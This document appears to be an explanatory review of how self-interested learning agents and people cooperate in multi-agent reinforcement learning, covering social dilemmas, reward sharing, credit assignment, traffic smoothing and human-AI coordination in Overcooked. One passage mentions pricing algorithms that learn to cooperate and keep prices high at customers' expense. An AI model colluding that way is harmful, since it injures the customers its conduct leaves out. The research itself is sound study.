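# Cooperation between self-interested agents and humans in multi-agent learning

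## Individual interest and group interest among learning agents

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn at once in a shared environment. How well each agent does depends on the others' behavior, which changes as they learn. Much of the research is about whether agents with their own rewards learn to cooperate in ways that leave the group better off, and what developers can do when they don't.

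In a hypothetical market, twelve manufacturers buy the same electronic part from two suppliers. Five use software agents to do their purchasing. The agents come from different developers, and each is meant to cut its owner's costs. The other seven manufacturers employ human buyers. Every few weeks, each buyer sends the suppliers a forecast of what it will need. Honest forecasts would let the suppliers plan production and shorten everyone's wait. But when the part runs short, the suppliers ration it in proportion to the forecasts, so any single buyer does better by overstating its needs. If all twelve overstate, the forecasts are useless for planning, and every buyer is worse off than if all had told the truth.

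This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The buyers form a mixed population, a group made up of people and of artificial agents with different owners, objectives and training. The five software agents are self-interested in the narrow technical sense that their developers trained or instructed them to maximise only their own reward or their owner's. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, expected learning agents to face dilemmas like this one with both people and other agents as their use spread through the economy. Developers could try to build more obliging agents, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course, points out that developers can make money from agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

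### Learning alone and learning in company

Most experiments on this subject use reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. An agent observes its situation and takes an action, then the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. For example, a purchasing agent might observe stock levels and past deliveries, choose what forecast to send, and receive the money it saved as its reward. The agent's policy, usually a trained neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards normally count for less than immediate ones because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

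Agents commonly adjust their behavior through Q-learning or policy-gradient methods. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random. In policy-gradient methods, the agent adjusts its policy directly, in small steps that raise expected reward.

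The standard model for several learners is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the combined actions of all the agents. In most of the games below, each agent sees only part of the state, much as a buyer sees its own warehouse but not its competitors'.

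The reward functions determine the type of game. In a common-interest game, every agent receives the same reward, so the agents' interests don't conflict, though they can still fail to coordinate. In a purely competitive game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Games between these two extremes are called mixed-motive games. Du and colleagues use football to show how a change in rewards can turn a common-interest game into a mixed-motive one. Teammates who care only about winning will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player receives a bonus for the goals he scores himself, his teammates can no longer rely on him to pass.

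### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The smallest mixed-motive game that contains a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs arise if each player has an income of 1 and can spend it to give the partner 2. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by keeping the money: 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection therefore dominates, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies where neither player would gain by changing its own policy alone. It also gives the pair the lowest total, 2, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation.

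When the game is repeated, a player can make its behaviour depend on what the partner did before. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects once, then defecting for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth more whenever γ exceeds one half. For a patient player with γ = 0.9, it is worth 20, against 12 for defection. Grim trigger is a harsh form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is a milder form.

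But mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game too. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and brings no later benefit. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if the players are patient enough, almost any average payoff that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can arise in some equilibrium. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that having so many equilibria makes cooperation possible but leaves the outcome undetermined. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on how they learn.

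### Why independent learners drift to defection

The simplest way to train agents together is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But whenever one agent improves its policy, the problem facing the others changes, a difficulty researchers call non-stationarity.

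In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents usually learn to cooperate less, which is worse than learning slowly or unstably. Wolfe and Plotkin's simple model shows why. It describes a player by the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference between the two, r, measures how strongly the player reciprocates. If I cooperate slightly more often, I lose 1 for each extra act of cooperation, and my partner responds with r extra acts, each worth 2 to me. I therefore gain from cooperating more only if r is greater than 0.5. A partner who cooperates 80 per cent of the time after I cooperate and 40 per cent after I defect has an r of 0.4, so I still do better by cooperating less.

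Two untrained agents behave almost randomly, so neither responds much to the other, r is near zero, and both learn that defecting earns more reward. As they defect more, there is less reciprocity for either to discover. An independent learner's update accounts for how its partner's current policy responds to a move, but not for how defecting now changes the policy the partner later learns. An agent that could foresee this change might refrain from defecting.

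Experiments support this. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), ordinary learners came to defect in every situation in the repeated game, including right after mutual cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that all played one another and updated simultaneously, with the same cost-to-benefit ratio as in the table above. When all the agents learned at the same speed, every agent ended up defecting unconditionally.

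The drift is a strong tendency, but it is not inevitable. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave their agents different learning speeds, the population settled instead on a generous form of tit-for-tat, with payoffs near the best possible. The slow learners kept their initial willingness to reciprocate long enough for the others to find it worthwhile to reciprocate too. This is encouraging because learning speeds would naturally vary in a real mixed population. But each of these agents adjusts just two numbers and has exact information about which direction improves its payoff, whereas a neural network learning from noisy experience does not.

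*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which cooperation is stable between independent learners that remember the previous round. Two cooperative strategies can be stable. Grim trigger requires γ to exceed the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit, but it tends to break down when patient agents make occasional random moves. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last round and defects otherwise, holds up much better, and the simulated agents learned it reliably. However, it requires a higher γ, above the cost divided by the difference between benefit and cost. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, grim trigger has the same one-half threshold as before, but the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is 1, which no agent that discounts the future can meet. With a benefit of 3, that threshold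 falls to one half. Whether self-interested learners can sustain cooperation by themselves may therefore depend on fairly small differences in the payoffs.

Random exploration also affects whether agents cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of Q-learners that never stop exploring. A system deployed in a changing market would probably have to keep exploring too. The pairs move between cooperation and defection without settling on either, but for some payoffs and learning settings they cooperate most of the time. Meylahn and Schäfer derived a boundary separating these cases from the rest. It predicted their simulation results well, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a classification measure with a maximum of 1.

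The study is motivated by pricing algorithms, where two sellers who cooperate with each other keep prices high at their customers' expense. If social welfare is the sum of all parties' payoffs, it includes the customers' payoffs, so what counts as cooperation in the two-player game can lower welfare overall.

### Dilemmas that take skill

In a matrix game like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move, but real cooperation takes many actions over time, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced sequential social dilemmas to capture this. These are Markov games in which cooperation and defection are whole policies. To test whether a game qualifies, a researcher runs each pairing of cooperative and defecting policies and enters the average payoffs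 in a two-by-two table. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns at exploiting each other. Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating with it), fear (defecting against a defector earns more than being exploited by it), or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues built two such games for pairs of independent Q-learners. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that earns no reward but temporarily removes a rival from play. After 40 million training steps, agents had become aggressive where apples were scarce but mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are near it when one of them catches it. The payoff tables derived from both games included prisoner's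 dilemmas, so a matrix model would treat those cases alike. Yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The hard skill in Gathering is aiming the beam at a moving rival, while in Wolfpack it is hunting together. Learners may therefore fail to cooperate because of bad incentives or because the cooperative behaviour is difficult.

Later research has relied more on two other games, Harvest and Cleanup. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes five-player versions played on a grid. In both, a player earns 1 for each apple it collects. Players can also fine one another, in which case the player who fines loses 1 and the player fined loses 50.

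Harvest tests restraint in using a common resource. Apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing an apple if three or more apples are close by, and a 0.5 per cent chance if there is only one. A spot with none nearby stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent that strips a patch gets all of its apples now, but the whole group loses everything the patch would have produced later.

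Cleanup tests whether agents will give up reward of their own to maintain a shared resource. As waste builds up in a river, apples grow more slowly in a field some distance away. They stop growing once waste covers 40 per cent of the river, and each episode begins just past that point, so at least one agent has to clean before any apples can grow. That agent collects no apples while it cleans, but everyone in the field benefits.

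Hughes and colleagues confirmed that both games are social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or free-ride and comparing what each kind earned. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game, partly because the reward for taking an apple is immediate, while the damage appears much later, when it is hard to connect with the act. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) still treats both games as standard benchmarks, using seven-player versions from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments. Scores from the five-player and seven-player versions are not directly comparable.

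### Who controls the training

The alternative to independent learning is central training, in which one developer trains all the agents and can use information that no single agent has. In the most popular method, a component called the critic receives every agent's observations and actions during training and estimates how well the agents are doing. Each agent's policy uses only its own observations, so the developer can discard the critic after training and let the agents act separately. Du and colleagues note that a central controller is rarely available outside simulators, video games and robotics.

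Developers often combine central training with a shared objective, but the two are separate choices. Under a shared objective, every agent receives the same reward, usually the sum or average of all their individual rewards, which turns a mixed-motive game into a common-interest one. Developers can also train agents centrally while leaving each with its own reward and critic.

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with other agents that are learning alongside it. Agents can be trained this way whether they pursue individual or group interests. The independent learners in Gathering and Harvest, for example, trained only with each other. A purchasing agent trained this way has no experience with the seven human buyers or with agents built by other developers.

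A developer who controls every agent can remove the dilemma by sharing the reward among them. No one can do this when the agents have separate owners, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) still calls cooperation among self-interested agents "a fundamental challenge". Researchers have proposed four other approaches. A developer can give its own agent social motives, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes or a habit of reciprocity. A developer can also build a learning-aware agent, which takes into account how its behaviour changes what its partners learn. The parties can themselves change the game through payments, binding contracts or a mediator that acts for those who delegate to it. Finally, a planner, which is a central learner outside the game, can set incentives and rules for all the players.

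## The case for training agents on a shared objective

Suppose one company bought all twelve manufacturers in the earlier example and gave the purchasing to its own software agents. It could reward each agent for the whole group's savings. An agent that overstated its needs might still get more parts for its own factory, but the shortage it caused at the other eleven would lower its reward. No agent would have a reason to exaggerate, and the suppliers would get forecasts they could use.

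A developer who controls all the rewards can thus remove a social dilemma instead of training agents to cope with it. Suppose each player in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma receives the average of the two payoffs. Each then gets 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one does, and 1 if both defect. Cooperating raises a player's reward by half a point whatever the partner does, so the players don't need to be patient, remember earlier rounds or punish anyone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated game with the original payoffs, but not with the averaged ones.

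The agents still have to learn who should do what, and much of the research on shared objectives is about this remaining problem.

### Training together and acting alone

A company that owns every agent could have one central controller choose all their actions, but the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a battle from the strategy game StarCraft II in which ten units each choose among 18 actions. A central controller would face about 3.6 trillion combinations at every step and would need a constant connection to every unit.

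Centralised training with decentralised execution avoids both difficulties. During training, the central critic learns to predict the group's future reward. Each agent's policy, which uses only that agent's observations, shifts towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward. After training, the agents act without the critic.

The critic's extra information helps with non-stationarity. If a purchasing agent's costs rise because a teammate has changed its forecasts, an independent learner may wrongly attribute the rise to its own last order. A critic that takes the teammate's forecasts as input can separate the two causes. Du and colleagues note that a single critic is enough when all agents receive the same reward, but agents with private rewards each need their own.

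Central learning doesn't always improve teamwork, though. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026, still under peer review) compared independent Q-learners with a central version that learned one table of values for a pair's 25 joint actions. Two predators hunted two prey on a grid. Central learning made both predators and prey perform worse, and centrally trained predators coordinated no more than independent ones. It helped only on the smaller of two grids, when both predators took the best joint action from the table and caught faster prey in 42 per cent less time. On the larger grid, the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. A predator could catch prey alone in this game, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require teamwork.

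### Dividing the credit

A shared reward reflects how the whole group did, so an agent can't tell from it whether its own actions helped. If one agent cleans the river in Cleanup while another wanders about, both receive the same reward. The idle agent may never learn to work, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

Du and colleagues review several remedies, including three from 2018. One of them, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), compares what an agent did with what it might have done, while holding the other agents' actions fixed:

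credit for action a = Q(a, others' actions) − Σ π(b) × Q(b, others' actions)

Here Q is the critic's estimate of the group's future reward, π(b) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action b, and the sum is over all the agent's possible actions. Suppose Q is 10 if the agent cleans and 4 if it picks apples, and the agent is equally likely to do either. The average is 7, so cleaning gets a credit of +3 and picking apples gets −3.

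Value decomposition networks (VDN) instead split up the estimate. Each agent has its own value function, and the group's value is their sum, Q₁ + … + Qₙ, which the developer trains on the team reward. Each term depends only on one agent's observations and action, so the agents maximise the sum when each picks its own highest-valued action, without searching through trillions of combinations. But a sum can't represent how the value of one agent's action depends on another's simultaneous action. The third method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the terms in more complicated ways, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the total. This condition ensures that the agents' separate choices still form the joint action that the network estimates to be best.

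### How much sharing a dilemma requires

A developer can also share rewards only in part. In the scheme used in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, each of n agents keeps a proportion s of its own reward Rᵢ and receives an equal portion of what each of the others gives up:

R′ᵢ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

The agents are fully self-interested when s = 1. When s = 1/n, each agent weights all agents' rewards equally, which gives the team reward.

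In the prisoner's dilemma n is 2, so a player puts weight s on its own payoff and 1 − s on its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 and defecting is worth 3s, so cooperation is a best response if s ≤ 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 3(1 − s) and defecting is worth s + (1 − s) = 1, which again gives s ≤ 2/3. A player can therefore weight its own payoff twice as heavily as its partner's and still have no reason to defect.

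Players in larger groups may need to share more of their rewards before they gain by cooperating. Suppose each of n players has 1 and can pay it into a fund that multiplies contributions by k and divides the result equally among everyone. If each player keeps a fraction s of their reward and splits the rest equally among the others, a player gains by contributing when s is below k/n. With k = 3, the threshold is 0.75 for four players and 0.43 for seven.

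The highest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate is the game's self-interest level. It is a property of the game rather than the agents, and a high level means that a little sharing resolves the dilemma. Harvest and Cleanup have no simple payoff table from which to calculate it, so the researchers estimated it by training agents. They started with one agent and added others until there were seven, each learning independently from its own reward. In Harvest, groups of two to four agents harvested sustainably, but larger groups stripped the patches. The researchers then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each. This was a demanding test because the agents started out selfish, and sharing had to move them out of a bad equilibrium.

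The results near the threshold were as follows, with total group reward averaged over five training runs:

| Weight on own reward (s) | Own reward relative to each other agent's | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 : 1 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 5 : 2 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 : 1 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 5 : 3 | 524 | 4,289 |

The researchers put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. In Harvest, an agent could therefore value its own apples two and a half times as much as any other agent's without harming the group. A team reward sets s at 0.14. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs. The researchers used a 10 per cent significance threshold, at which the Cleanup result at 0.29 counted as worse than the best. At the more usual 5 per cent, it would not have, and the estimate would have been one step higher.

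They also trained agents that had only played alone. In both games, agents trained at the self-interest level did better than agents with a full team reward. The researchers suggest that a larger personal reward makes it easier for an agent to learn what its own actions achieve.

Sharing rewards didn't solve the problem of coordination. In Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected less than one trained agent did alone, so all seven would have been better off if six had stayed out of the way. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing didn't help at all. The agents already had an incentive to eat mushrooms that also benefited others, but they often failed to discover this in ordinary training.

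### Why some selfishness can help

An earlier experiment had found a bigger advantage for partly selfish agents. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) gave each agent a "credo" of three weights, adding up to 1, for its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. In their version of Cleanup, six agents formed three teams of two, and all had the same credo. The researchers tried 21 combinations of weights and trained each eight times.

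Fully selfish agents did worst. Fully aligned agents, which learned only from the average reward of all six agents, earned 230.3 each per episode. Agents that gave a weight of 0.2 to their own reward and 0.8 to the population's earned 305.5, or 33 per cent more than the fully aligned agents. Those that gave 0.2 to their own reward and 0.8 to their team's earned 299.4, or 30 per cent more than the fully aligned agents, even though they were not directly rewarded for how the other two teams did.

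The gains came from a better division of labour. In a typical run, four of the fully aligned agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much of the pickers' reward that they never learned to pick apples, although the group would have gained if some had. With a small personal reward for picking, two agents cleaned and four picked.

These weights can be converted into the earlier formula. A weight of 0.2 on oneself and 0.8 on the average of six agents gives s = 0.2 + 0.8/6, or one third. Each agent then values its own apples two and a half times as much as another agent's. This is close to the later study's estimate for Cleanup, a ratio of 2 or slightly more. The agreement is only approximate, because the two experiments used different group sizes and tried only a few weights, but it is some evidence that the benefit of partial selfishness in Cleanup is not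 specific to one set-up.

These results don't show that selfishness helps groups in general. Radke and colleagues also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is a single move and agents don't have to learn separate roles. Fully aligned agents learned to cooperate with everyone, and cooperation generally fell as the weight on their own reward rose. In Cleanup, a personal reward seems to help because it gives each agent a clearer signal to learn from. Both studies used individual learners without the credit-assignment methods described above, so better central training might have closed some of the gap.

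Li and colleagues tried to use both kinds of signal in a method called altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA). Ordinary training changes a policy in the direction that most reduces a loss, which here is a reward with its sign reversed. AgA instead uses the direction

ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_cᵀξ_c)

where ξ_c is the gradient of the group's loss, ξ collects the gradients of the agents' own losses, and H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss. The first term improves the group's result and the second brings in individual interests. The last pulls the policies towards points where the group's gradient is zero. Since some of these points are unstable and make poor solutions, the method chooses the sign of λ so as to approach stable points and move away from unstable ones.

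In a two-player public goods game with a maximum total payoff of 3, AgA reached 2.90, agents trained directly on the collective reward reached 2.81, and self-interested agents reached 2.32. AgA also came first in Cleanup, Harvest and the StarCraft battle, where it won 92.64 per cent of the time against the game's built-in opponent. In the battle, both AgA and the agents trained on the collective reward used a central critic, so a better critic can't explain AgA's lead over them.

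But the larger tests used only three runs each. In Cleanup and Harvest, AgA's collective objective also included a term meant to spread rewards evenly, which may account for some of its lead over ordinary team-reward training. Each AgA update took nearly three times as long as an ordinary one, though AgA needed fewer updates in the public goods game. Because the calculation combines all the agents' gradients, a developer needs access to every agent's training to use it.

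### One hundred cars in morning traffic

All these agents played only with other artificial agents. Experiments in road traffic test a shared objective among people. In dense traffic, small changes in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves as each driver reacts to the car in front. A car that drives more smoothly can absorb part of the wave and save fuel for the drivers behind it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports field experiments in which one controlled car did this among human drivers on a circular road. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) puts the fuel saving for the cars on the road at 20 to 40 per cent.

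In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The cars drove in the morning rush hour on five days, and the team trained more than 150 people to drive them, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). As Jang and colleagues explain, the automated system controlled only speed and following distance. The cars didn't communicate with one another, but a central server used road data about three minutes old to give them target speeds designed to reduce energy use and keep traffic flowing.

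The cars therefore shared an objective, but their learned controllers weren't trained together. In the training simulator, a single automated car drove ahead of 24 simulated human drivers. The researchers then compared controllers in simulations where 4 per cent of cars were automated. The combination they chose for the road improved fuel economy by 21 to 30 per cent when a stop-and-go wave passed, by 3 per cent at a bottleneck, and not at all in free-flowing traffic.

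Results from the road are less certain. The consortium aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10 per cent, but it calculated energy use with vehicle models, so its estimates depend heavily on the accuracy of those models, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) acknowledges. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) gives a figure of 15 to 20 per cent savings around the controlled cars, but this is a second-hand summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, and even there the field data only "suggest" it.

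The team tested several controllers, all designed to smooth traffic. The test had no comparison fleet in which each car served only its own passengers, so it can't show that a common objective worked better than individual ones. Drivers behind an automated car benefited from smoother traffic without having to cooperate, although they could exploit the car by cutting into the gap in front of it. The researchers added lane changes to their simulator to check how well the controllers handled this. The test better supports the claim that one operator's fleet can pursue a common goal among people who don't share it, at least when the goal doesn't depend on their cooperation.

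### When one party can set everyone's reward

Reward sharing is easiest when all the agents have the same owner. Suppose instead that two owners agree to train their agents for the prisoner's dilemma with s = 1/2. Both agents cooperate and earn 2 each. If one owner secretly sets its agent's s back to 1, that agent defects and earns 3, while the other keeps cooperating and earns 0. Each owner is therefore tempted to abandon the scheme, so the owners now face the dilemma that their agents faced. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* avoids this problem by assuming that the agents commit to the scheme in advance.

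Separate owners would also have to transfer something of value, whereas a developer in a simulator only has to change a number. After training with shared rewards in Cleanup, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. A single owner of all the agents would not object, but if the agents had separate owners, the cleaner's owner would accept this only if the others paid for the cleaning.

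The developer also has to know who belongs to the group. Critics and value functions learn from the behaviour of particular teammates, and the right amount of sharing can depend on the number of teammates. Radke and colleagues point out that purely pro-social agents may not be possible where different manufacturers build the agents or where people take part. In those settings, an agent trained to rely on its teammates may meet partners with other objectives.

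Finally, someone has to decide what counts as the group's welfare. Suppose three agents can receive either 10, 1 and 1, or 3 each. The first outcome has the higher total, but the second is better for the two agents that would otherwise receive 1. Du and colleagues suggest using a measure of inequality alongside the total, but the result still depends on what the developer measures. The fully aligned agents in the credo study scored perfectly on equality because they all received the same reward, even though some picked hundreds of apples and others hardly any. The developer also has to decide who belongs to the group. The joint profit of the pricing algorithms in the previous section, for example, leaves out their customers.

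## Why a shared objective can fail among people and other developers' agents

Suppose a developer trains purchasing agents together on a shared objective until they all forecast honestly, then offers them to the twelve manufacturers. Some accept, while others keep their human buyers or use agents from another developer. Cooperation can fail in four ways. Owners may refuse the shared objective. Self-interested buyers may exploit the agents that follow it. Buyers who want to cooperate may have different habits. Another developer may have trained its agents for a different idea of what is good for the group. A method that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the others.

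### Owners need not accept the objective

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, think independent agents are unlikely in practice to have identical payoffs or to fully disclose their preferences. Companies also won't be able to read each other's source code. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but the prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why a self-interested owner might refuse to adopt a shared objective.

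Suppose agents meet once, at random, and a share p of them always cooperates. A cooperator earns 2 if it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, so it expects 2p. A defector earns 3 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, so it expects 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Defecting therefore raises an agent's expected payoff by 1, however many others cooperate. If 90 per cent of agents cooperate, for example, a cooperator expects 1.8 and a defector 2.8. By contrast, driving on a particular side of the road becomes worthwhile once enough other people do it.

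The population still does better with more cooperators, since the average payoff is 1 + p. An owner who switches to defection gains 1 and reduces their partner's payoff by 2. If owners copy whichever agents earn the most, cooperation will decline and the average payoff will fall.

This calculation assumes that agents meet only once and that the cooperators cooperate unconditionally. When the same parties meet repeatedly and respond to each other's behaviour, cooperating can yield more than defecting, as it did with grim trigger. A contract or regulation could also penalise defection. But in those cases, the owner's reason to cooperate is the reciprocity, contract or regulation, not the shared objective.

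### Cooperating with a partner that defects

A shared objective can still fail after an owner adopts it. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, points out that if agents see only cooperation during training, their developer can't be confident about how they will react to defection later. Agents trained together do meet some defection early on, when they act almost randomly, but they meet less and less of it as they all learn to cooperate.

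Agents trained on a shared objective also have little reason to respond to defection. With the averaged payoffs from the previous section, an agent earns more by cooperating with a defector than by defecting in return, even though the defector is exploiting it. In Baker's experiments, agents with fully shared rewards and no uncertainty about those rewards never learned to reciprocate.

In a single meeting with a selfish partner, then, the shared-objective agent gets 0 and its partner gets 3. Someone who cares only about total welfare could still defend the shared objective, because this total of 3 is higher than the 2 that two defectors would have produced. Compared with mutual defection, the agent gives up 1 and its partner gains 2.

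However, the agent's owner bears the whole loss. The owner would have earned 1 with a selfish agent, so it has a reason to withdraw the cooperative one. If it does, the improvement disappears.

The defence also looks weaker if the two meet repeatedly. A self-interested partner that learns will learn to defect against an agent that cooperates unconditionally. Over 100 rounds, their combined payoff is then 300. If the agent instead defected for the first ten rounds, and this led both to cooperate for the remaining ninety, the total would be 20 + 360, or 380. Tolerating defection can therefore be a mistake even when the goal is to maximise total welfare, but an agent trained only with cooperative teammates has had no opportunity to learn this.

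### Habits that strangers do not share

Agents can also fail when everyone wants the same thing. Agents trained in self-play have done well against people in games like Go without having trained with them. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggest that this is because those games are competitive. If an agent plans for a perfect opponent and the opponent makes a mistake, the agent does better than it expected. In a game with a common payoff, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, an agent expects its partner to make the best move, so it chooses a path worth 8. The partner makes a different move and both get 1.

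To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, including some so cramped that the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

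The researchers trained some agents in self-play, some within a population of learning agents, and some with a model of a human player. They made the model by behaviour cloning. They took about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen and trained a network on part of them to predict a player's next action. They then paired each of 60 people recruited online with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the other kinds. They did better in three of the kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

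The researchers' observations suggest that the self-play agents had trouble because people didn't share their habits. In a kitchen with two pots, these agents used only the top one. If the human filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for a soup that never came. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to go round in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Either habit would have worked with a partner who shared it.

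Self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones. The researchers suggest that people learned the agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the simulated human could not do. An agent that scores low with a simulated human may therefore do better with real people, but possibly only because the people are doing all the adapting.

### Training with more varied partners

Another possible explanation for these results is that the human model, which behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, simply exposed the agent trained with it to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because their population-trained agents had also done badly with people. But agents that learn together in a population can end up playing alike.

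*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple way to make training partners more varied. In this method, Fictitious Co-Play, the developer trains 32 agents separately in self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they develop different habits. The developer saves three versions of each agent: one from the start of training, when it can hardly play, one from halfway, and one from the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them.

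The early versions were essential, because agents trained only with fully skilled partners seem almost unable to work with beginners. With a simulated human, agents trained on all three versions delivered 10.6 soups per game, against 4.7 for agents trained only with fully skilled partners. With partners that acted randomly, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with agents from every training method. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play, in an ordinary population or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

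Varied artificial partners helped at least as much as a model of real people, which lends support to the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. But human data may still be useful, because the human model in this comparison drew on only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had used.

Training with varied partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation those partners show. All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play learned to maximise the same score, but a person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the tomato soup anyway, which made it worthless. Strouse and colleagues, who developed Fictitious Co-Play, had warned that it could produce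 poor partners if people approached a task differently from what the task's reward function implied.

People also don't share a single style that an agent could learn. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen, and their movements followed several different conventions. The best agent had trained with partners chosen to have different conventions. People scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner (3.25), though with so few participants the difference was only just statistically significant.

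*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a way to get more training partners from existing data. The developer trains a generative model on records of cooperative play and uses it to produce new simulated partners. When paired with newly recruited people, agents trained this way outscored those trained directly on the original simulated partners, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play. The best results came from also using human data to choose which partners to generate. This method also depended on what was in the records. When none of the recorded partners had used tomatoes, the resulting agents didn't learn to use them and did poorly with people.

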